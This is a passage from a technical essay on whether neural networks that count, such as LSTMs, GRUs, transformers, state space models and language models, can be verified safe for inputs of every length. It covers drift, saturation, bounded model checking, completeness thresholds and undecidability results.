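instead of 0. Suppose the network accepts when the cell is less than 0.5 away from zero. The error grows by 0.01 per pair, so it uses up this margin after 50 pairs, and the network rejects $a^{50}b^{50}$. One more $b$ takes the cell from 0.5 to −0.48, so the network accepts $a^{50}b^{51}$. By $n = 150$ it takes two extra $b$'s. The trained LSTM failed in the same way, first by one letter and later by more. If its margin was also half a step, its error was only about 0.002 per pair.

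Drift builds up with every letter, so it affects shallow words too. Fifty repetitions of "()" use up the same margin. In the running example, a network that adds 0.99 for each $u$ and subtracts 0.98 for each $d$ gains 0.01 on every $ud$. After 1,901 repetitions its count is 19.01, and one more $u$ brings it to 20. The network then emits "unsafe" on a word of 3,803 letters whose true depth is 1. An automaton that is correct for the ideal counter up to depth 8 covers this word but gives the wrong answer for the network.

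Drift can also be too small to matter in a test. Suzgun and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on 10,000 balanced words with one bracket type and 2 to 50 letters, then tested them on 5,000 words of 52 to 100 letters. Nine made no mistakes and the tenth made one. The median accuracy was 84% for GRUs and 7% for simple RNNs. With two bracket types, the best LSTM got 1.46% of the long words right, but that failure has little to do with length, since no LSTM got half of the short test words right.

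A network that gets one word wrong may still get longer ones right, so Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, recorded the five shortest words that each network got wrong, instead of only the first. Some of their LSTMs failed on short words but got many long ones right, usually when the training set contained more long words than short ones. In their set-up, the network predicts which letters can come next, and $ab$ is particularly hard because it is the only word of $a^n b^n$ in which the first $b$ is also the last.

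A network that starts as a perfect counter can lose that ability when training continues. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* starts from exact "golden networks" and continues to optimise them. For one bracket type, an evolutionary search with the two standard penalties on weight size, or with no penalty, produced networks whose test loss was 7.5% to 15.1% above the theoretical optimum. Their training loss was below the optimum because they had overfitted the training sample. The search could therefore lower its training loss by giving up exact counting. A penalty on the number of bits needed to describe the network kept the test loss within 0.1% of the optimum. Gradient descent also moved the golden networks away from the exact solution, and it can't use the description-length penalty, which isn't differentiable.

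### Saturation

A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, so its count can't keep rising forever. In the simplest case, the count rises normally to some limit and stays there if more $u$'s follow. With a limit of 15, the word $u^{30}d^{15}$ brings the network's count to 0 while the true count is 15. If a count of 0 means a machine is off, the network outputs "off" while the machine is still 15 steps up.

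A network like this is a finite automaton, so L* with a perfect teacher would return an exact DFA. But if the extraction stops before the limit, the automaton it produces represents only ordinary counting.

The GRUs in the 2018 experiment counted less precisely. The one trained on $a^n b^n$ began to confuse neighbouring counts long before it reached any fixed limit. On $a^{1000}b^{1000}$, some of its state values tracked the count within a bounded range and became erratic after about 1,750 letters.

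### Transformers: a guarantee without a starting point

Transformers have no counter cell that can drift, but they too may fail on inputs longer than those in training. Much of the theory of when they succeed uses C-RASP, a small programming language that can combine information from different positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. A C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets of one type, because running counts of the opening and closing brackets are enough.

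Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a guarantee for tasks that have such a program. Their idealised learner sees the correct answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$ and picks a transformer that fits them and is close to the simplest possible, by a particular measure of simplicity. For every such task there is a length $N_0$ such that, whenever $n > N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$. The proof has three steps:

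1. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms for the learner to choose from.
2. Each incorrect algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length.
3. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each of the incorrect algorithms, only correct ones remain.

The theorem covers one-type brackets and $a^n b^n c^n$, but it gives no practical bound on $N_0$, and real training doesn't follow the idealised procedure. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that such bounds cannot be computed for C-RASP in general. For a finite-precision fragment, they are computable but exponential.

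C-RASP has predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on words of up to 50 letters and tested them on words of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages, the transformers generalised on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One of the failures was the set of words over $a$, $b$ and $e$ in which the last letter other than $e$ is $b$. A two-state DFA recognises this language, so a small automaton for the intended task is not evidence that the transformer will handle long inputs.

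A harder test produced fewer successes. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the way a transformer represents where each symbol stands), with five random starts each. On one-type brackets of unlimited depth, only one of the 135 runs, which used no positional encoding, stayed above 90% accuracy up to size 256. No run did so on brackets with a maximum depth of 4, although six states are enough for a finite automaton to recognise that language. Transformers did generalise when deciding which of two symbols occurs more often, which also takes counting. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any of the six other theories compared.

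These tests mostly vary length. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) separates length from depth by placing completed brackets before a nested sequence. Small transformers attended little to the completed brackets and had trouble mainly with the depth of the brackets they still had to close.

### State space models: states that training never reached

State space models such as Mamba can process inputs of any length, but several studies have found that Mamba often performs worse beyond its training length, as *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) notes. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. According to their unexplored states hypothesis, training covers only the states that arise in short sequences, and longer sequences produce states that the model was not trained to handle. In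 one Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the spread of the state values had almost doubled by token 8,192.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's most practical remedy starts each training sequence from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens kept working on sequences of up to 128,000. They mainly measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. The models also improved at retrieving and copying information from long inputs, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test exact counting.

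If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to extraction. A partition built from short runs contains only the states those runs reached, and these states are likely the ones the model handles well.

### Language models lose count abruptly

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 language models to count the items in a list of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a". They increased the length one item at a time and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Where the test identified a limit, it was far below the maximum test length of 3,000. The median was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 350. Newer models may count further, and any model that can run code can avoid the problem, but the test did not allow tools.

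Accuracy falls suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to a tenth of the capacity. This alone doesn't rule out drift, because a drifting counter also gives exact answers until its margin runs out. The wrong answers are more informative, because a drifting counter would be off by one, then by two. Past their limits, some language models are off by exactly 100, and others give round numbers. In six open models, Dai and Fan could still read a weakened signal of the true count from the early layers after the answers had become wrong. In the last layer they examined, the signal decreased as the true count increased.

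Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not change the median counting capacity across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Reasoning did help models track objects through a series of swaps, where they can write down the current positions. Dai and Fan argue that it doesn't help in the same way with counting because a note such as "57 so far" is of little use when nothing in the list shows which item was the 57th. The list's format also mattered, as one model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

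Testing short lists would not have revealed these limits. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly, but in Dai and Fan's tests, a Qwen3.6 model lost count at around 40. Copying can fail just as suddenly. In *SepSeq* (2026), a Qwen3 model copied every test list of up to 256 numbers correctly, but only 14% of those with 257 to 512 numbers and none of the longer ones.

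Models show a similar limit in nested reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no problems that required chains of logical steps. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10, and several approached 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. All the inputs were well within the models' length limits. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests measuring how deep a single model call can reliably go and splitting deeper tasks over several calls.

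Some declines are gradual. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models random problems with up to 500 elements, including bracket matching and addition. The probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with size, as it would if each element carried the same small risk of a mistake. For addition, the decay scale was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. A few hundred short tests would give warning of such a decline, because even with a scale of 364, about 3% of answers would already be wrong at 10 numbers.

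### One shallow automaton, four networks

A fourth possibility, after saturation, drift and abrupt failure, is that the counter works perfectly but the network responds unsafely to a high count. The unsafe network in the running example behaves this way. The table compares it with three variants that use the same threshold of 20 but count differently.

| How the network counts | Shortest unsafe word | Where a warning might be visible |
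|---|---|---|
| Saturation: stops at 15 | none | in the state, if the steps shrink on the way up |
| Drift: adds 0.99, subtracts 0.98 | $u^{21}$ | in the state, which is 0.01 after $ud$ |
| Abrupt failure: exact to 15, then jumps by 100 | $u^{16}$ | possibly nowhere below 15 |
| Exact | $u^{20}$ | in the acceptance function, which contains the threshold |

On short words of depth 8 or less, all four networks have the same rounded counts and never emit "unsafe". An extraction that uses only these words can return the same automaton for all four, with the verdict "safe", but that verdict is correct only for the network that saturates.

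The automaton therefore shows no sign of any of the four patterns. It even hides drift that is visible in the network, because a block that contains both 0 and 0.01 treats them as the same state. Someone who inspected the LSTM's cell after a few pairs could estimate how many more it would take to use up the margin. An exact counter's state contains no error, so the only clue is the threshold, which is easy to read in a network with one unit but may be hard to find in a large one. The threshold can also be far beyond the reach of any practical test, since some constructed transformers have an enormous shortest accepted word.

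### When is a wrong count unsafe?

Almost all the failures above are failures of accuracy. Whether one is also a safety violation depends on which words are bad. The LSTM violates the property "accept only words with equally many $a$'s and $b$'s" when it accepts $a^{257}b^{258}$, and that word is a witness. Its rejection of $a^{257}b^{257}$ is a mistake but does not violate the property. The GRU's first witness against the same property is $a^{39}b^{40}$ or a shorter word. Weiss and colleagues therefore demonstrated violations of a formal property, although no application relied on these networks.

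The evidence is weaker for language models. Dai and Fan consider silent counting failures relevant to safety and argue against trusting models with long autonomous work based on benchmark scores alone. But they observed no unsafe action, and they state that they have not shown that such work requires counting. An agent told to stop after 100 failed attempts could miss the limit if it had to count identical attempts in its context. If it numbered each attempt in a log, it would only have to read the last number.

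Learning to count better can make a network less safe. The saturating network in the table miscounts every word that takes the true count above 15, and it never emits "unsafe". If further training taught it to count correctly to 20, it would emit "unsafe" on $u^{20}$.

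## When does checking all inputs up to a fixed length prove safety for every length?

Random tests give no certainty about untested words, even short ones. Checking every word up to some length $k$ can establish a bounded-horizon guarantee that no word of $k$ letters or fewer violates the property. But a network that passes at one length can still fail at the next. In the running example, the unsafe network passes at $k = 19$ and fails at $k = 20$ because $u^{20}$ violates the property. For some kinds of machine, though, passing the check at a certain length proves that all longer words are safe too. The kind of memory the machine has determines how large that length is and whether it can be computed.

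### Bounded model checking

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking in 1999 as a way to find errors in digital circuits. For a chosen $k$, the method writes a single logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run of at most $k$ steps reaches a bad state:

$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \mathrm{bad}(s_i).$$

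Here $I$ requires $s_0$ to be an initial state, $T$ requires each state to follow from the one before it, and the last part requires at least one state to be bad. If a solver finds a solution, it gives the states of a violating run. If there is no solution, the user raises $k$ and tries again. When $k$ increases by 1 each time, the first violation found is also the shortest.

For a recurrent network, the $s_i$ are state vectors and $T$ is the update rule. The check then amounts to unrolling the network into a feedforward network with one copy of the update for each letter. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) points out that the unrolled network becomes very large as the time bound grows. A network with an exact counter needs less computation to check, because many words lead to the same state vector and the search can treat those words as one. There are more than a million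 words of 20 letters over $u$ and $d$, but the unsafe network has only 21 possible counts after reading them.

Biere and colleagues tested the method on a circuit that shares a resource among several users. They removed some assumptions from its design so that a request could wait forever. With eight users, the new tool found the error in less than a second, while the standard version of the model checker SMV took 9,449 seconds and an improved version took 118. For the correct design, they could report only that there was no counterexample of length 5 or 10, because they didn't know how long a counterexample might have to be.

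### Completeness thresholds

The missing number is a completeness threshold, a length $k$ such that if the property holds on all words of up to $k$ letters, it holds on all words. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues observe in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that the smallest threshold is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest counterexample if it isn't, so it is 0 for the safe variant and 20 for the unsafe network. But finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether the system is safe, so it doesn't help. A useful threshold has to hold for every machine of a certain kind and size.

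If a finite automaton with $n$ states accepts any word, it accepts one with at most $n-1$ letters, so checking every word up to that length is enough to tell whether it accepts any. Suppose the shortest accepted word had $n$ or more letters. While reading it, the automaton would pass through at least $n+1$ states, counting the first, so some state would occur twice. Cutting out the letters between the two occurrences would leave a shorter accepted word, which is a contradiction. *Decidability and Shortest Strings in Formal Languages* (Alpoge, Ang and colleagues, 2011) notes that this bound is tight. In the running example, the 21-state DFA that records whether the network has ever emitted "unsafe" reaches the bound, since its shortest accepted word has 20 letters.

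Proving that two machines are equivalent requires checking longer words than proving that one of them is safe. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025), if a DFA has at most $n$ states, its answers on all words of up to $2n-2$ letters determine its answers on all longer words. So if a network is known to behave like a DFA with at most $n$ states, an extracted automaton of that size that agrees with it on those shorter words agrees with it on every word.

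Hardware verifiers often use a different threshold, the diameter, which is the largest number of steps in any shortest path between two states. It can be much smaller than the number of states. An unbounded counter has no finite diameter, because counting from 0 to $c$ takes at least $c$ steps, for every $c$. Counter machines still have a threshold, because they accept according to their control state, whatever the count.

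### One counter

*Shortest Paths in One-Counter Systems* (Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a one-counter automaton with $n$ states accepts at least one word, it accepts one with at most $14n^2$ letters. The automaton may be nondeterministic and test its counter for zero, but each step can change the counter by at most 1.

The proof starts with the same cutting argument. A configuration is a control state together with a count, and a shortest run never repeats one, so it visits each count at most $n$ times. If the count never rose above some fixed multiple of $n$, the run would have a length proportional to $n^2$ at most. But the count may have to rise to around $n^2$, in which case this argument gives only a cubic bound. For runs that go high, the proof therefore uses loops:

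1. On the way up, the run contains a loop that raises the count by some amount $A$, and on the way down it contains one that lowers the count by some amount $B$.
2. Repeating both loops many times lifts the middle of the run so far above zero that changes there cannot make the counter run out.
3. Pieces can then come out of the middle wherever their total effect on the count is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of $A$ and $B$. Changing the number of repetitions of the two loops makes up for the difference.

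The rest of the proof adds up the lengths of these shortened parts and shows that the total stays within $14n^2$.

To apply the theorem to the unsafe network, we have to write it as a one-counter automaton that can test its counter only for zero. One way is to use 20 states for the counts 0 to 19 and one state for "20 or more", with the counter holding the excess over 20. This gives 21 states and a threshold of $14 \cdot 21^2 = 6{,}174$, far above the 20 letters actually needed.

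Other machines of the same size need much longer words. Chistikov and colleagues describe one made of two cycles, which for cycle lengths of 10 and 9 works as follows. From a start state, the machine enters a cycle of ten states and adds 1 at every step. It can leave this cycle only after a multiple of ten steps. It then goes round a cycle of nine states, subtracting 1 at every step, and can leave only after a multiple of nine steps and only if the counter is at zero. A final step takes it to the target state. If the letters are $u$ for the steps up, $d$ for the steps down and $s$ for the final step, the machine accepts exactly the words

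$$u^i d^i s, \quad \text{where } i \text{ is a positive multiple of both 10 and 9.}$$

The smallest such $i$ is 90, so the shortest path to the target goes around the first cycle nine times and the second ten times, and takes $90 + 90 + 1 = 181$ steps. The counter has to reach 90 on the way.

Now suppose that a network behaves like this machine and the target state means "unsafe". An extraction limited to words of up to 100 letters would classify every word as safe and return a one-state DFA. Random testing would do no better. With an average word length of 9 and three equally likely letters, the sampler from the discussion of statistical guarantees draws $u^{90}d^{90}s$ with probability about $2 \times 10^{-96}$.

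The shortest accepted word can be long even when the counter stays low. Another machine in the same paper raises its counter to 9 and then takes ten steps for each decrease. It also has 21 states, including an extra one that tests for zero at the end.

| One-counter machine with 21 states | Letters in the shortest unsafe word | Highest count on that word |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe network of the running example | 20 | 20 |
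| Up to 9, then ten steps for each decrease | 101 | 9 |
| Cycles of 10 and 9 | 181 | 90 |

The theorem also limits the depth that a check has to cover. Its proof gives a run of at most $14n^2$ steps that starts and ends with the counter at zero. Reaching a count of $h$ takes at least $h$ steps, and returning to zero takes at least $h$ more, so the automaton's counter never has to exceed $7n^2$, which is 3,087 for 21 states. A truncation at that depth has $21 \cdot 3{,}088 = 64{,}848$ configurations, which a computer can search in well under a second. If the search finds no violation, the machine is safe at every depth. This conclusion depends on the bound on $n$, since a truncation normally proves nothing about deeper words.

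### A stack

Machines with a stack are easiest to study through context-free grammars, which describe the same languages as pushdown automata. A grammar generates words by replacing variables according to rules. For example, the rules $S \to aSb$ and $S \to ab$ generate $a^n b^n$ for every $n \ge 1$. In Chomsky normal form, every rule replaces a variable with either two variables or a single letter. Every context-free language without the empty word has a grammar of this form.

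If such a grammar has $v$ variables and generates any word, it generates one with at most $2^{v-1}$ letters. The derivation of a word can be drawn as a tree, with the starting variable at the top and the letters at the bottom. If the same variable occurs twice on a path down the tree, replacing the part below the upper occurrence with the part below the lower one gives a shorter word. In the tree of a shortest word, each path therefore contains at most $v$ variables. Gullà (2024), in *A short survey around the pumping lemma for context-free languages*, shows by induction that a tree whose longest path has $v$ edges has at most $2^{v-1}$ letters, since each step except the last at most doubles the number of branches.

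Some grammars reach this bound. The rules $A_1 \to A_2A_2$, $A_2 \to A_3A_3$ and so on, ending with $A_v \to a$, generate only one word, which has $2^{v-1}$ letters, or 1,048,576 when there are 21 variables.

The grammar for a pushdown automaton may need many more variables than the automaton has states. *Parikh Image of Pushdown Automata* (Ganty and Gutiérrez, 2017) describes the textbook conversion to a context-free grammar, which has a variable for each triple of a state $q$, a stack symbol $X$ and a state $q'$. The variable generates the words that take the machine from $q$ with $X$ on top of the stack to $q'$ with $X$ removed. With $n$ states and $p$ stack symbols, there are $n^2p$ of these variables plus a starting variable, and putting the rules into Chomsky normal form can add more. The threshold is therefore exponential in at least $n^2p$.

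Ganty and Gutiérrez also show that this exponential growth actually occurs. For any $n$ and $k$ of at least 1, they construct a pushdown automaton with $n$ states and $k + 2n + 4$ stack symbols that accepts only one word, and that word has at least $2^{n^2k}$ letters. With 5 states and 15 stack symbols, the word has more than 33 million letters. If that word were the only unsafe input, a bounded check would have to cover inputs of at least that length to find it.

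Someone who has the grammar doesn't need the threshold, because deciding whether a grammar generates any word takes time proportional to its size, as Alpoge and colleagues note. The threshold matters when only the network and an upper bound on the grammar's size are available. It is also specific to safety. A length of $2^{v-1}$ is enough to tell whether the grammar generates any word, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable length is enough to determine *which* grammar of a given size produced the answers.

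### Two counters

With two counters there is no computable threshold. Minsky (1961) proved in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program. His machines had two tapes, each blank except for a marked end, so a tape could store only the reading head's distance from that end. Each tape therefore acted as a counter that the machine could raise, lower and compare with zero.

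The construction stores the Turing machine's entire memory in one counter as the number $2^k 3^{2^x}$, where $k$ encodes the contents of the tape and $x$ is the position of the head. Each operation of the Turing machine becomes a series of multiplications and divisions by small numbers, using the second counter as working space. For example, to multiply by 5, the counter machine repeatedly lowers the first counter by 1 and raises the second by 5 until the first reaches zero, then moves the result back.

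No algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for two-counter machines from their size. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given machine halts. We would have the machine read a letter at each step, count halting as the violation, and run the machine for as many steps as the threshold. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. The worst-case length of the shortest violation must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the machine's size. Each machine still has a threshold, either 0 or the length of its shortest violation, but no general method finds it.

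Undecidability also makes it impossible to compute length bounds in general for C-RASP, the counting language from the discussion of transformers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any word, even if the program nests its counting operations only two levels deep. The proof turns each system of whole-number equations into a program that accepts a word only if the numbers of its different letters solve the system, and that accepts at least one word for every solution. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have a solution. If a length bound could be computed for these programs, checking all words up to that length would decide whether the equations have a solution.

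### Adding the property

So far the machine itself has had an "unsafe" output. More often the property has its own automaton, which reads the same word and recognises the bad ones. One can run the two side by side as a single machine whose states are pairs, one from each. If the network is a one-counter machine with $n$ control states and the property automaton has $m$ states, the combined machine has $nm$ control states and still only one counter. Its threshold is

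$$14(nm)^2.$$

The other thresholds change in similar ways:

| Network | Threshold alone | Threshold with an $m$-state property automaton |
|---|---|---|
| DFA with $n$ states | $n-1$ | $nm-1$ |
| One-counter automaton with $n$ states | $14n^2$ | $14(nm)^2$ |
| Grammar in Chomsky normal form with $v$ variables | $2^{v-1}$ | $2^{vm^2}$ |
| Two-counter machine | none computable | none computable |

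Alpoge and colleagues show that the bound for two DFAs is tight for all sizes. The bound for grammars follows from a construction in *Period growth and co-context-free groups* (2026) that uses $vm^2 + 1$ variables for the words that a grammar and an automaton have in common.

One example is the property "never emit 'unsafe' on a word of depth 1 or less". A three-state automaton can recognise these words, with one state each for a true count of 0, a true count of 1 and "has been higher". For the 21-state version of the unsafe network, this property raises the threshold from 6,174 to $14 \cdot 63^2 = 55{,}566$.

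If the property needs its own counter, the combined machine has two counters, and in general there is no computable threshold. A requirement such as "accept only if the brackets balance" can therefore make this method unusable for a one-counter network, unless the two counters always move together and a single counter can replace them.

### Who supplies the number of states?

Using any of these thresholds requires knowing that the network behaves as a machine of the given kind with at most $n$ states. Tests alone cannot prove this, because for any tested length, some network gives the same answers on all the tested words and emits "unsafe" on a longer one. L* doesn't prove it either, because its final DFA gives only a lower bound on the number of states, not an upper bound.

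The size of the network is also a poor guide to how long the checked inputs must be. The unsafe network has a single ReLU unit. Raising its limit from 20 to 1,000,000 changes one number in the acceptance function and makes the shortest unsafe word a million letters long. Chistikov and colleagues' theorem implies that any one-counter automaton that accepts the same words must have at least 268 states, since $14 \cdot 267^2$ is less than a million.

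A wrong assumption about the number of states can invalidate the proof. Suppose that a trained network drifts slightly, adding 0.9999 on $u$ and subtracting 0.9998 on $d$, and that someone treats it as the exact counter with 21 states. To verify the property about shallow words, they check all words of up to 55,566 letters and find no violation. But the network outputs "unsafe" on a word of depth 1 with 380,003 letters, made of 190,001 repetitions of $ud$ and one more $u$. The network is still a one-counter machine, but it tracks the count in units of 0.0001, which takes around 200,000 control states, so the length bound for 21 states doesn't apply.

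Without a bound on $n$, a passed check still proves that the network is safe on every word checked, which may be all a user needs if the system never accepts longer inputs. A pass at length $k$ also shows that the network is either safe at every length or too complex for $k$ to be a threshold. The table gives the largest machines for which a pass would prove safety at every length, if the machine includes the property.

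| All words checked up to length | DFA | One-counter automaton | Grammar in Chomsky normal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 states | 1 state | 5 variables |
| 100 | 101 states | 2 states | 7 variables |
| 1,000 | 1,001 states | 8 states | 10 variables |
| 10,000 | 10,001 states | 26 states | 14 variables |

A two-letter alphabet has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ words of up to 100 letters, so checking them all is already hard for a network whose state vectors rarely repeat. That check would prove safety only for one-counter machines with one or two states. If the network's counter is exact, merging equal states makes even the 6,174-letter check easy, at about 12,000 steps of the network.

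Verifiers of ordinary software sometimes have a threshold for only part of a program. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) discusses a program that handles an array and a list. Checking arrays of size 2 covers all array sizes, but the list has no known threshold, so the guarantee for the whole program holds only for lists up to the checked bound. The array threshold still reduces the work, so the verifier can raise the list bound from 10 to 15.

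## Do finite precision and a limited input length make the problem finite?

The completeness threshold for a finite automaton depends on an upper bound on its number of states, and computer hardware seems to impose one. A real machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network running on it can reach only finitely many state vectors. The network can therefore be represented exactly by a finite automaton, and there is a length beyond which no further checking is necessary. On this view, infinite-state models are idealisations, because no physical computer has infinitely many states.

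The argument is valid for recurrent networks. How much it helps depends on the number of states.

### How many states a real network can have

If a network's state consists of $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{kD}$ different values. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a finite automaton with one state for each value reproduces the network exactly. The ten-unit LSTM that counted to 256 in the 2018 experiment has two state vectors, so at 32 bits per number its state takes $2 \cdot 10 \cdot 32 = 640$ bits.

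| Network | Bits of state | Largest possible number of states |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU unit, as in the running example | 32 | $4.3 \times 10^9$ |
| LSTM with 10 units | 640 | $4.6 \times 10^{192}$ |
| LSTM with two layers of 50 units, as in the bracket experiment | 6,400 | $3.9 \times 10^{1926}$ |

For the one-unit network, the argument works in practice. In 32-bit floating point, whole numbers are exact up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, where adding 1 no longer changes the result. The safe variant, which moves in steps of 2, likewise stops at 33,554,432. It can therefore reach 16,777,217 different counts, and a computer can list them all within seconds and confirm that none of them is 21, which proves that this network is safe on this hardware. With two such units there could be $2^{64}$ states, which would take almost 600 years to list at a billion per second.

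A network may reach far fewer states than its bits allow. An extraction that merges only identical vectors would show whether it does, and on real hardware such an extraction always finishes eventually. But a trained network whose gates don't fully saturate may rarely return to exactly the same vector, and 640 bits are enough to give every word of up to 639 letters over $u$ and $d$ a different vector.

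The exact automaton also depends on the number format, so a proof for one format is not a proof for another. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a counter with steps of 1 stops at 256. This is the deterministic merge with the cut at 256, so the count after $u^{260}d^{256}$ is 0 instead of 4. Suppose the unsafe network's threshold were 300. In 32-bit arithmetic, $u^{300}$ would be unsafe, but in bfloat16 the count would never reach 300 and the network would be safe.

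The automaton that these finiteness arguments guarantee has a state for every reachable vector. They do not support using a small extracted automaton in its place. A 200-state DFA learned with L* is a different machine, and it may accept strings the network rejects, reject strings the network accepts, or both.

### No general algorithm in exact arithmetic

Theorems about exact arithmetic still matter for real networks, because a network with 32-bit numbers can behave like its idealised version until it needs a number that 32 bits can't represent accurately. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that a recurrent network with 886 units can simulate any Turing machine. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, extended this result to single-layer ReLU language models, which read one symbol per step and give probabilities for the next.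 They proved that no algorithm can decide whether two such models assign the same probabilities, or whether such a model gives any string a probability above a given number $c$.

Whether any string has probability greater than $c$ becomes decidable if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. One can then list strings until the remaining probability is below $c$, when no unlisted string can exceed $c$. But no computable function of the model's size bounds the length of the most probable string, so one cannot calculate from the model's size a limit on how long the list will be.

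Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied these constructions to extraction. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU language model matches a given probabilistic automaton, even if the automaton has one state and the alphabet one letter. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether some word in a DFA's language has a probability above a threshold, which is the safety question when the DFA recognises the bad words. Their proof uses a DFA that accepts every word, so it is already undecidable whether the network accepts any word at all. A perfect teacher for L* would have to decide this whenever L* proposes a DFA that accepts nothing.

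Restricting the comparison to words of up to $m$ letters makes it decidable, but it still takes time exponential in the number of digits of $m$ in the worst case. Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that estimating the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities, for words up to a given length, is NP-hard even when the network uses only 2 bits per number. However, the network in that proof has no useful memory, so the hardness comes from the probabilistic automaton.

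The Turing machine simulation stores a stack in the digits of one number, at two bits per symbol. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits for its digits, so on real hardware the stack would overflow after about 12 symbols. Counters use bits much more efficiently.

### Checking a counter machine's transcript

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use counters to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary state space model accepts any word. Each layer of their models updates its state by

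$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

and passes the result through a small ReLU network. The proof starts from Minsky's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a two-counter machine halts. For each such machine, it builds a state space model that checks transcripts of the machine's runs. Each letter of the input names one action (raise a counter, lower it, or test it for zero) and the control state that follows. Three layers are enough:

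1. The first layer adds 1 for every "raise" and subtracts 1 for every "lower", so it has both counts at every point in the transcript.
2. The second layer recovers the previous control state and checks that the machine's rules allow the step. A zero test, for instance, is an error unless the count is 0.
3. The third layer adds up the errors.

The model accepts a word if there are no errors and the last control state is the halting one. It therefore accepts some word exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided whether the model accepts at least one word would also solve the halting problem.

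The second layer's update is linear, but its state must still retain the previous bit. It uses the rule $h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$, which shifts older bits two binary places to the right at each step. On the bits 1, 0, 0 the state is 1, then 0.25, then 0.0625. A ReLU network can tell whether the bit before a 0 was 1 or 0, because the state is between 1/4 and 1/3 in the first case and at most 1/12 in the second.

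After $n$ letters neither count exceeds $n$, so each needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits. The theorem therefore still holds if the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, a transcript of a million steps needs about 20 bits per counter. With a constant number of bits the proof fails, because a long enough run overflows the counters. At 32 bits, though, overflow takes many millions of letters, and up to that length the model on real hardware can do everything the proof requires.

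### Transformers that multiply letter counts

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for softmax transformers with only two attention layers. These transformers have no position encodings, and each position can attend to the whole word, so the answer depends only on how often each letter occurs.

The construction uses averaging to multiply. Attention with equal weights on all positions can compute the fraction of positions that hold an $a$. A ReLU step replaces this fraction with 0 at every position that does not hold a $b$, and averaging again gives the fraction of $a$'s times the fraction of $b$'s. A transformer can therefore test whether the letter counts solve a polynomial equation, so it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts at least one word, for the same reason as for C-RASP.

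For example, a transformer could accept the words with $x$ $a$'s and $y$ $b$'s for which

$$x^2 - 61y^2 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad y \ge 1.$$

The smallest solution is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$, so the shortest accepted word has 1,992,473,029 letters, a length one could not guess from the size of the model or the number 61.

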